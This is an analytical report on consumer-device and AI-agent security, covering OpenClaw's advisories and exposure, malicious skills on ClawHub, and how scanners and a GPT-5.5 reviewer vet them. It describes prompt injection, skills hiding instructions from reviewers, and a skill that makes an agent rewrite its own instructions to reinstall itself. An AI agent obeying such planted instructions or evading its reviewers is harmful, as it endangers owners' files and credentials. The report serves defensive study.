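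Google and its partners dismantled the XCPE botnet in November 2026, after finding that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had put malware on more than 1.3 million of its television boxes. Videostrong sold criminals access to them. A unique password on each box would not have helped, because the manufacturer installed the malware itself. Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests, but Videostrong evaded them by loading the malware when a buyer first switched the box on, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The fake Trezor app got past Apple's review in much the same way, by changing after approval.

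### Whether new devices are safer

Researchers can rarely measure the use of default passwords directly, because testing one means logging in to a stranger's device. *Am I Infected?* avoided this for ethical reasons and checked only whether a device's model had a known factory login, so its data can't show how many owners had changed it.

Manuals give a rougher indication of how common default passwords are. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for consumers, cites a survey of 270 consumer devices in which researchers could obtain manuals for 170. Eight of those manuals (4.7%) documented a default password, though the true share could be higher because some makers may ship one without mentioning it. The study also examined six devices, far too few to represent the market, and found no shared default passwords. One of the six, the Tapo C210 camera, keeps its local account off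 until the owner creates a password, whereas the cameras Mirai infected shipped with default passwords.

Compliance with the paperwork rules looks much worse. Vigilance Security Magazine reported that 92 of 124 products failed the UK requirements in checks by SafeShark, a testing company. Only 41% of makers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and only a quarter of product websites gave the security support date that the law requires. These figures can't show whether compliance is improving, because there was no earlier round of the same checks. SafeShark has an interest in finding failures because it sells the tests, but a missing web page is easy to verify, and many makers evidently felt little pressure to add one.

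Light enforcement may be one reason. OPSS groups its published enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no heading for device security. It may have dealt with some makers privately, but a private warning does little to deter other makers.

The law arguably came too late. Britain banned shared passwords 92 months after Mirai, and by then attackers had a decade's worth of insecure devices and new ways to reach them. Jurisdiction also limits the law. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of Mirai's early infections, and neither California nor Britain can regulate what people buy there. In the first half of 2026, Brazil was the largest source of attack traffic that Cloudflare recorded.

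The law's defenders can reply that botnet size is the wrong test of a rule for new products, and that shared passwords do seem to have become rare. Large makers also tend to sell similar models in many countries, so a British rule may improve cameras sold in Brazil. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to the law. Mirai had already embarrassed several large manufacturers, and EN 303 645 specified what to change almost four years before the UK made it compulsory.

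Both sides are probably partly right. The password rules seem to have worked against the weakness that Mirai used in 2016, but they have had little visible effect on the number of hijacked devices. A fairer test would compare infection rates for similar devices made before and after April 2024. If the newer devices are just as easy to hijack, attackers have moved on to weaknesses that the rules don't cover.

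## OpenClaw's code and its exposed installations

OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix, but, as with home routers, each owner runs a separate copy and may leave it out of date or open to the internet. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the program on 24 November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later.

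Two separate measures show mass adoption starting that week. Li and colleagues report that the project's growth peaked on 30 January, at about 17,000 new GitHub stars a day. Stars measure only interest, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found the same surge in use. Censys scans the internet for reachable machines, and the number of copies it could see rose from around 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. January 2026 is therefore a sound starting point for measuring how quickly the ecosystem hardened, although a second surge followed in China in March and the project had more than 360,000 stars by late April.

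Steinberger ran the project alone until January, and it had no security response team when he opened it to other contributors. On 14 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project, SecurityWeek reported. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit. The jobs site Simplify, on its page *OpenClaw Foundation*, dates the foundation's role to 8 July. In its announcement, OpenClaw named ten staff, including six engineers, and listed the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

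The same announcement claimed 4.5 million new installations a week without explaining how they were counted. That weekly figure is about twelve times the project's total stars in April, so it probably includes automatic downloads and short-lived test copies. Still, OpenClaw is no longer a volunteer project with little to lose from abuse. Microsoft and Nvidia have built products on it, and Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on its security.

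### What the program can reach

Suppose the owner sends OpenClaw a message on Telegram. An adapter for that service checks that the sender is on a list of permitted people and passes the message to the Gateway, the program's central switchboard. The Gateway hands it to the agent, which adds its memory and any skill instructions and sends everything to a language model. If the model answers with a command, a separate process on the owner's machine checks that the command is on a list of allowed commands and runs it. The command runs inside a container isolated from the rest of the machine if the sandbox is on; otherwise, it runs directly on the machine with the owner's access to files.

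An agent set up this way can read documents, use saved passwords, control a browser already logged in to websites, and send messages as its owner. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that every stage has the same privileges, so no internal barrier contains a mistake in one of them. The mistakes are often ordinary, such as a missing permission check, but they do more damage here because of what the program can access.

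### Six hundred advisories in fifteen weeks

A security advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) collected 470 advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April, or 6.3 a day. Zhang and colleagues found 602 by 15 May, which implies 132 more in 30 days, or 4.4 a day.

One study's total can be subtracted from the other's only if both counted the same thing. Zhang and colleagues took every published advisory from GitHub's records, while Suwansathit and colleagues describe theirs as "filed", which could include reports that the maintainers later rejected. Steinberger wrote in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's site, that the project had received 1,309 reports by 30 April and published 535 of them. That date is halfway between the two studies' end dates, and 535 is almost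 exactly halfway between their totals of 470 and 602, so both studies must have counted published advisories, or something very close to them.

| Period in 2026 | Days | New advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |
| 16 to 30 April | 15 | 65 | 4.3 |
| 1 to 15 May | 15 | 67 | 4.5 |

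Advisories averaged 6.3 a day, with a burst in late February, when new ones arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the previous ones. The rate then fell by more than half, but had stopped falling by mid-April.

More than half of the 470 advisories concerned two parts of the program: the Gateway (121) and the adapters for messaging services (119). Another 77 concerned the check on commands, and 69 concerned the code that carries out the model's requests. Only 28 involved the distribution of plugins and skills, and 11 involved the text the model reads, where prompt injection occurs. The number of advisories is a poor measure of the risk from prompt injection, because developers publish them mainly for faults they can fix in code, and nobody has a code fix for a model that obeys a malicious email.

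The record is harder to follow after May. Radical Notion, which tracks vulnerabilities, lists 680 OpenClaw entries in the public CVE catalogue, but it does not date that total, which includes related products such as the Windows companion program. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 629 OpenClaw advisories on 23 September in *Agents on the Patch Path*, more than for any other project. They included only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed, so at least 629 had been published by then, and therefore by November.

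If OpenClaw had kept publishing 4.4 advisories a day, it would have reached about 1,180 by 23 September. Publication may have slowed sharply over the summer, but some of the gap between that projection and the recorded count may be advisories that GitHub's staff had not reviewed, so the gap doesn't show how much publication slowed.

### What a flood of advisories shows

The number of advisories depends on how many faults a program has and on how hard people look for them. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the "honeymoon", the period between a program's release and its first disclosed vulnerability. Across widely used operating systems, servers and applications, the length of the honeymoon depended mainly on how familiar people were with the system, and much less on code quality.

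OpenClaw's honeymoon lasted 68 days measured from its release, but only two days measured from the start of its surge. The January relaunch changed the code, but the number of people examining it changed far more. The security company AISLE used an autonomous AI system to find 15 of the first 73 published vulnerabilities. Advisories rose for other projects too. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories across all software in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years.

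Attackers may have been slower than researchers. A honeypot (a decoy machine that records attacks) described by the SANS Internet Storm Center first recorded probes for the program on 10 March, 40 days after the surge began. One decoy can easily miss earlier scans, and it could not have detected malicious skills. Radical Notion also found that none of the 680 CVE entries were in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. That is mildly reassuring, although attacks on home computers often go unreported.

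Whether all this fixing makes a program safer depends partly on the age of its code. In *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) traced vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in the operating system OpenBSD to the versions that introduced them. Of these vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent, so the old code was getting safer. The improvement was slow, though. The old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and OpenBSD's developers were unusually careful about security.

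OpenClaw has hardly any old code. To apply the same test, a researcher would have to date each vulnerable line. If most of the vulnerabilities were written before February and fewer remain to be found, developers are cleaning the program up. If vulnerabilities keep appearing in newer code, the way the program is built is producing them. Zhang and colleagues recovered the vulnerable code behind 446 advisories, which is much of the material this test needs, but they used it to evaluate code scanners. Without the test, there is only weaker evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

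### The case that the program is being cleaned up

Steinberger argued that many of the reports had little value. The maintainers had closed 746 of the 1,309 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Many in effect described the agent's ability to run commands, a basic function, as a vulnerability. He called every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy" and said that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly. The maintainers judged the reports themselves and have an interest in calling them invalid, but the project has also published 535 advisories, which suggests that it does not hide its faults.

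An outside audit also supports him. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the program over the summer and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two high in severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). About a third of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied had been rated high or critical. Serious faults seem to have become harder to find, although 24 is a small sample and the auditors and the maintainers may have graded severity differently.

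### The case against the design

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the design for many of the faults. OpenClaw checks permissions separately in each part of the program instead of applying one policy everywhere, so developers can fix a mistake in one place and leave it in another. Its 15 messaging adapters each had their own check on who could give orders. Several of these checks relied on details such as a display name, which a stranger can change to match the owner's.

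The check on commands had a similar problem. It judged a command by its text, but the same action can be written in many ways. Some programs accept shortened option names, for instance, so a rule that looks for a dangerous option by its full name will miss the abbreviation. Suwansathit and colleagues also showed that an attacker could combine three separate vulnerabilities, none rated critical, to take over the host machine without logging in.

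In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. They found the same failure to separate trusted from untrusted input throughout the program, but did not confirm the reported problems by attacking the software.

OpenClaw's number of repeat vulnerabilities is striking but weak evidence, because it mostly reflects how many advisories the project has. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) looked at four types of vulnerability in JavaScript packages and found that 50 of OpenClaw's 56 advisories repeated a type its developers had already patched. For AI agents and tools as a group, the median gap between such repeats was 11 days, compared with 2.8 years for other libraries. But only the first advisory of each type is certain not to be a repeat, so any program with 56 advisories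 in four types would have close to 50 repeats.

The Trail of Bits audit is better evidence for the design problem, though it also supports Steinberger. It repeatedly found permissions that were lost between the steps of a task, one thing known by several internal names, and checks on something other than what the program then used. These closely resemble the faults of February and April. Developers have probably removed many of the worst mistakes, but as long as permission checks remain scattered, each new feature could introduce more of the same kind.

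### Counting exposed installations

An exposed installation is one that a stranger can reach over the internet. By 25 January, a researcher had found hundreds of open control panels (MITRE, 2026). Later counts used different methods, so the sharp rise and fall between them may not reflect a real change in the number of exposed installations.

| Date in 2026 | Count | What the scanner counted |
|---|---|---|
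| 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages titled with either of the two older names |
| 3 February | About 17,500 | Control pages titled with any of the three names |
| 9 February | 40,214 | Pages with the program's icon |
| Later | 135,000, then over 220,000 | A live dashboard's running figure |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Machines that answered a probe that day |

The figure for 9 February comes from the security company SecurityScorecard. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the company found 24,034 installations when it searched by page title, and 40,214 when it later searched by icon. Some of the increase was real growth during the study. The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 internet addresses, so a count of addresses would have been almost a third lower.

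*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, shows most clearly how the search method affects the count of exposed installations, because it ran several searches on one database. A search by page title returned 17,590 results, while a search for an exact match on the page's contents, limited to the program's usual ports, returned 6,801. A reader who mistook these for counts from two different dates would conclude that exposure had fallen by more than half.

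Penligent, a security vendor, traces the two highest figures to press reports about SecurityScorecard's dashboard. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes the March count as a sharp fall from a February peak. Exposure may well have fallen, but the counts of 220,000 and 63,070 come from two companies with different methods. Censys's own figures roughly tripled between January and March, though it used different techniques for those counts too. The March count is the latest in the series and is now eight months old, so it is weak evidence of exposure today.

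Censys found that most of the installations it could reach still required a login token, so not everyone who found them could get in. In late January, researchers found a flaw that let a malicious link steal the token and take control of the agent, even if the agent accepted connections only from its own machine. Exposure counts leave out vulnerable installations of this local-only kind.

### Default settings

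Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw accepted connections from other machines by default. Censys wrote that the owner had to change a setting to allow them, while SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw listened on every network connection. The accounts may differ because people installed it in different ways. In a sample of 2,500 addresses, Hunt.io found that 98.6% belonged to hosting companies, where owners often set up programs to be reachable from elsewhere.

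Most of the installations Censys saw on 31 January already required a login token. But Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had never enforced a sandbox itself, and in his post Steinberger advised companies to turn it on. A release in late February, described in *npm openclaw 2026.2.24*, added a check that warns owners when several people seem to be sharing one agent, but the warning doesn't change the agent's permissions.

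ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a user's October test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The program's own audit flagged that the sandbox was off while web access was on, and the agent could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. This was one person's set-up, but the result matches Simplify's description of security defaults that stay off in OpenClaw 2.0. On this evidence, OpenClaw had not yet adopted restrictive defaults, so it is a censored case with a waiting time of at least nine months.

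Steinberger argues that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and that people who share an agent with strangers share its powers. He applied this defence to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. He objected that the researchers had disabled the guardrails and run the agents without a sandbox, so the results did not describe what ordinary users get. His objection is fair about the guardrails but less so about the sandbox, which ordinary users have to switch on themselves. Having a single trusted owner also doesn't solve prompt injection, because the agent still reads web pages and emails written by strangers.

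GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports that users complained when the maintainers set stricter default limits on the agent's working folder. Steinberger said the project had nevertheless accepted some loss of function for people running OpenClaw on a single machine, mainly to protect companies where many people use it. Anderson expected developers to resist security, but here users resist it too, because an agent that can reach fewer files is less useful to them.

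### How fast users update

The best evidence on updating comes from the flaw that let a link steal the token. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.1.29, and the details became public on 3 February, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. That day, 68.9% of the control pages in Hunt.io's data still had the title "Clawdbot Control", a name Steinberger had dropped a week earlier, and only 8.8% had the current name. The titles roughly show how old each copy was, because the program has had three successive names, which Hunt.io mistook for rival versions.

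Some of those records may have been several days old, which would make updating look slower than it was. But SecurityScorecard also found that most installations were running versions older than the fix. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates its report to 9 February, eleven days after the fixed version was released. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the vulnerable share as 63%.

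Both measurements come from the first two weeks and cover only exposed machines, whose owners may be less careful than most. A later survey would also have to separate updating from growth, since new installations can raise the share of up-to-date machines even if old ones are never updated, as they do with cameras and routers. A better survey would track the same machines and record how many days each took to install a fix.

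## ClawHub and the market for agent skills

Keeping OpenClaw up to date does not protect an owner who installs a malicious skill, because the agent follows the skill's instructions with whatever access the owner has given it. In January 2026 almost anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub. According to the security company Snyk, publishing required one file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account. Nobody reviewed uploads, and authors did not sign them. A user's guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that gives the minimum account age as 14 days, so OpenClaw may since have doubled it. That is still a short wait, and an attacker who already has an older account can publish immediately.

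### ClawHavoc and the first scans

The first known malicious uploads date from 27 to 29 January, just as the surge in users began. By 2 February VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with about seventy antivirus engines, had analysed just over 3,000 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) attributed 314 malicious skills to a single publisher.

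Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* dates the audit to 1 February and reports that 335 of the 341 malicious skills belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Such skills posed as useful tools, for example for stock prices or social media, and came with instructions to install an extra component first. The component was malware, often a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs. When VirusTotal examined one such skill, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the skill contained almost no code and the danger was in its setup instructions.

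Koi later raised its count of malicious skills to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). ClawHub had grown to about 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to about 8% even though the number of malicious skills had more than doubled.

OpenClaw responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February, nine days after the surge began. ClawHub computed a fingerprint of each skill and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had not yet analysed the skill, ClawHub uploaded it, and a language model summarised what the skill did. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills that the scan found malicious, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and rescanned everything daily. OpenClaw explained that the scan ran after a skill was published, and warned that it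 would miss skills that did their harm through ordinary language.

On 1 June OpenClaw announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia and described a check that takes place before a skill is listed.

### The check before listing

When an author submits a release under an owner name, ClawHub confirms that the author may publish under that name, validates the files, and stores the release as "pending" while scanners examine it. OpenClaw described three scanners in June. VirusTotal looked for known malware. OpenClaw's own static analysis searched code and text for risky patterns, such as commands that delete files. Nvidia's SkillSpector combined fixed rules with a language model to find hidden instructions, excessive permissions, and differences between a skill's stated and actual behavior.

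Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then read the skill along with the scanners' findings and the skill's origin and moderation history. This last stage, which OpenClaw calls ClawScan, gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, and no single scanner's findings determine the verdict. ClawScan rated one skill suspicious rather than malicious, even though SkillSpector had reported 173 findings about it.

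ClawHub has probably stopped using VirusTotal in this process since June. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for code released in July, describes a standard configuration that matches the one ClawHub runs. It consists of SkillSpector, the static scanner and GPT-5.5, and VirusTotal is optional. An older copy of OpenClaw's audit page still listed VirusTotal beside Tencent's scanner, so ClawHub may have kept using VirusTotal separately for a while. The current copy no longer lists it. OpenClaw does not seem to have announced the change.

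OpenClaw's *Publishing* states that users cannot find a new skill release in search, install it or download it until its audit checks pass. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, ClawHub does not publish the release. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*, an older page, describes much the same rule for packages.

ClawHub does not appear to have signing yet. Koc and colleagues marked it as "proposed" in their diagram of the process, and OpenClaw's current publishing steps do not include it. A fingerprint can show that a file has changed since publication, but not who made it. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an advisory from April, disclosed that OpenClaw had been able to install plugins from ClawHub without checking that the files were intact. Plugin authors can now use trusted publishing, according to OpenClaw. For skills, however, a GitHub login still does not prove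 who controls the account.

This evidence suggests that ClawHub has had mandatory automated vetting since about June 2026, four to five months after the surge began. The vetting probably did not start much earlier, because in May Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a malicious skill listed on ClawHub with no verdict.

The standard is low, though, because a skill can still be published after ClawHub flags it as suspicious. ClawHub's *SafeHub* listing, for example, advertises a skill that scans other skills for malware. ClawHub flagged it as suspicious but still offered it for installation, with a warning. SafeHub may well be legitimate, since security tools often resemble the malware they look for. The check also covers only skills on ClawHub, and owners can load skills from a folder or get them elsewhere.

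A slow scanner can also keep out a harmless skill, because ClawHub does not publish a release whose checks time out. OpenClaw's audit page describes tests meant to explain why scans had timed out, including the scan of a skill with a single file of less than 8 kilobytes.

### What the scanners disagree about

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, compared the three original scanners on 67,453 skills. The data came from 31 May and covered almost every public skill on ClawHub. They had expected the scanners to flag many of the same skills. For each pair of scanners A and B, they divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

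$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Static analysis and SkillSpector overlapped the most, with both flagging 3,511 (10.4%) of the 33,779 skills that either flagged. The overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis was only 6.5%. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

The 10.4% overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis understates how much they agree. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and static analysis only 4,434, so the overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of skills in general. VirusTotal and static analysis disagree more substantially. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap could have reached 85%.

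| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, for known malware | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and requested powers | 48.7% | 6.8% |

ClawScan rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14. Another 50 had no flags from any scanner, so ClawScan must have relied on other evidence, such as where the skills came from. If VirusTotal has indeed gone, ClawHub has lost the scanner that flagged nearly three-quarters of the skills ClawScan rated malicious. Tencent's scanner may catch some of the same skills, but it is designed to look for weaknesses in the instructions.

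These figures do not show which scanner is right. GPT-5.5 was given VirusTotal's findings before it produced its verdict, so the last column of the table partly measures how much it relied on each scanner. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that humans did not check the verdicts and warn against using them to estimate how common malicious skills are. Some of the 206 would not count as malware elsewhere, such as a browser tool that openly advertised ways around websites' bot checks.

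ClawScan may also have missed attacks written in plain language. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 157 malicious skills from other registries and found 84% of the harmful or risky elements in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in executable code. If attackers on ClawHub behave similarly, a process that finds most of its malicious skills through antivirus results is probably missing many others.

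ClawHub could block suspicious skills as well, but they made up 37.8% of the total. OpenClaw scans thousands of releases a day. If it scanned 3,000 a day and the same proportion were suspicious, it would have to reject or review more than 1,100 daily. Many of those would come from honest developers. For example, ClawScan rated a known OpenClaw maintainer's remote control for Roku televisions suspicious because the skill did not properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands. It is fair to warn users about that, but it is a poor reason to ban the author.

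### Why estimates of the malicious share differ

Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The highest estimate, from the security company Bitdefender, appears in Unit 42's report. In February, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at Snyk published a much lower one in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. The security company ESET put the share at one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. Palmer (2026) covered ESET's findings in July in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*. The lowest estimate comes from Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*.

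| Estimate | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, early February | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | Skills carrying a malicious payload | 17% |
| Koi, 1 February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills that Koi's audit judged malicious | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 3 February | 3,984 ever listed on ClawHub | Flagged by software, then confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
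| ESET, reported in July | Skills on several marketplaces | ESET's own classification | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two researchers | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues, 2026 | About 134,000 on LobeHub, Skills.sh and ClawHub | Flagged at a cautious threshold, then confirmed by hand | 0.1% |

One campaign accounts for most of the gap between Koi's figure and the lowest ones. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. That is close to the estimates from ESET and from Liu and colleagues, although the registries and methods differed. A single attacker can upload hundreds of near-identical skills in a few days, which greatly raises the malicious share of a registry with fewer than 3,000 skills. Liu and colleagues also found that one attacker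 was behind 54% of their confirmed cases, but this barely affected the share in their collection of 98,380 skills.

The reported share of malicious skills also depends on the standard of proof. Koi and the Snyk team examined largely the same registry two days apart, yet Koi's share was six times Snyk's 1.9%. Snyk's scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%, slightly more than Koi's share. But the team counted a skill as malicious only after confirming it by hand, and it did not have time to review everything the scanners had flagged, so 1.9% is a minimum. The 13.4% probably overstates the share of malicious skills, because a skill can have a critical problem without its author meaning any harm.

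Liu and colleagues used the strictest test. In January, they collected skills from two sites that list skills found in public GitHub repositories without vetting them. Software flagged 4,287 of them as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container with fake passwords and watched it for up to 60 seconds. Of these, 762 triggered an alarm, and two researchers working separately confirmed 157 as malicious.

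That test missed some attacks. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed suspects, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. That rate implies about 80 more malicious skills among all the unconfirmed suspects, which would bring the malicious share to 0.24%. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. Liu and colleagues do not establish how many of those were malicious. If all of them were, the share would be about 4%.

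A low share of malicious skills can also be a large number of them. If one skill in 300 is malicious and there are thousands of malicious skills, as Expert Insights says in its headline, the marketplaces must contain at least 600,000 skills. At least 2,000 of those would be malicious, several times as many as Koi ever counted on ClawHub.

The share of clearly malicious skills is probably below 1% outside a mass campaign, but it can exceed 10% during a campaign on a young registry. As with npm packages, a user's actual risk depends on what people install, so neither percentage measures it.

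### What still got through

Unit 42 searched ClawHub between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were screening skills after publication, and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the findings in late June. Two of the skills, one of which had received a "Pass", posed as trading assistants and led to password-stealing software. Both used the same kind of setup instructions as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described them.

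A third skill contained a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog publicly disclosed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed it without a better scanner by acting on JFrog's disclosure.

The last two contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice but steered users to links that could earn its publisher commissions, and the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to buy a new token, after its operator had already bought some at the lowest price. Antivirus software can't detect such a scheme because it relies on misleading people about the product's purpose, as the fake Trezor app on Apple's store did.

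All five predate the check described in June, so they are evidence against the previous scanning but do not test the new rule. However, running the same scanners at an earlier stage does not make them detect more. Etteib and colleagues found 131 malicious skills across three registries, 82 of them disguised as harmless, and SkillSpector and a Cisco scanner missed many of these.

In August the security company Zenity announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills. It had given each skill to a live agent in a sandbox containing realistic but fake passwords and files, then recorded what the agent did (Zenity, 2026). More than 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) or OpenClaw to download and run malware. One had gone undetected for several months and passed 250,000 installations, which put it among the 150 most popular skills on a major registry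 that Zenity did not name. In February, by contrast, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. The registries may be different, but Zenity's case shows that popularity does not guarantee that a skill is safe.

Some attackers copied existing skills and added code to steal login details later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Attackers had already used this method with browser extensions that turned malicious after gaining users. The number of victims is uncertain because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, attackers can inflate download counts. Zenity announced its findings while launching its own scanner and did not say how many skills it had tested, so the findings do not show what share of skills is malicious.

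ClawHub checks every new version of a skill, which should make this kind of delayed attack harder there. But it cannot check material that a skill fetches from elsewhere after installation, a weakness that skills share with Manifest V2 extensions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills depended on outside code or instructions that could change what the agent did. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reported that the security company AIR used this weakness in a harmless test skill, which passed every scanner AIR tried.

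Other attackers try to deceive the reviewer. In October VirusTotal published an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes some that conceal their instructions. The submitted skills are not a random sample of any registry, so they would be a poor basis for another estimate of the share of skills that are malicious.

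A language model that reviews skills can also read the harmful passage and still approve it. Etteib and colleagues tested a two-stage detector in which a small model picked out the passages most likely to influence an agent and a larger model judged them. In most cases where the detector missed a harmful skill, the small model had found the right passage but the larger one had cleared it. The researchers expect stronger models to do better. ClawHub's process has the same weak point because GPT-5.5 makes the final decision.

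Running a skill reveals behaviour that reading it can miss. Koc and colleagues call this the most accurate approach but consider it expensive and hard to apply to a whole registry. The cost may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Liu and colleagues processed 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one 64-core server, and ran the 4,287 suspicious ones, or roughly 1,400 a day. ClawHub could do the same for its suspicious releases with a few such machines. People would still have to review the alerts, and a one-minute test would miss attacks that start later.

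Registries usually remove malicious skills once somebody reports them. The two registries that Liu and colleagues contacted removed all 157. OpenClaw deleted the five that Unit 42 identified and banned the accounts behind them. It was slower in the first days. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report on 5 February, eight of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub. OpenClaw has since automated part of the work. According to its *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers and can ban an account automatically if the problem continues after a warning.

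Removing a listing does not remove copies people have already installed. Zenity found one skill written to make the agent change its own standing instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if the owner deleted it.

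## MCP servers and the directories run by AI companies

A registry can copy a skill's files and scan them. But an MCP server may run on its developer's own computer, where the developer can change the code at any time. The operators of a catalogue that lists the server can check which tools it offers, but not necessarily the code behind them. Almost anyone can list a server in MCP's official registry. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own directories for users of ChatGPT and Claude, and they decide what to include.

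### The protocol and its login rules

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. Exactly a year later, Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) called it the de facto standard for supplying models with context. MCP had clearly spread fast, but no single month marks the start of mass adoption, so the intervals here run from the release and are upper bounds. In late 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement.

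A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server needs a login if it reads somebody's email, but not if it only reports the weather. By August 2025, when the MCP project published a post on the subject, the protocol had adopted OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends the user to a login service, which returns a token if the user agrees.

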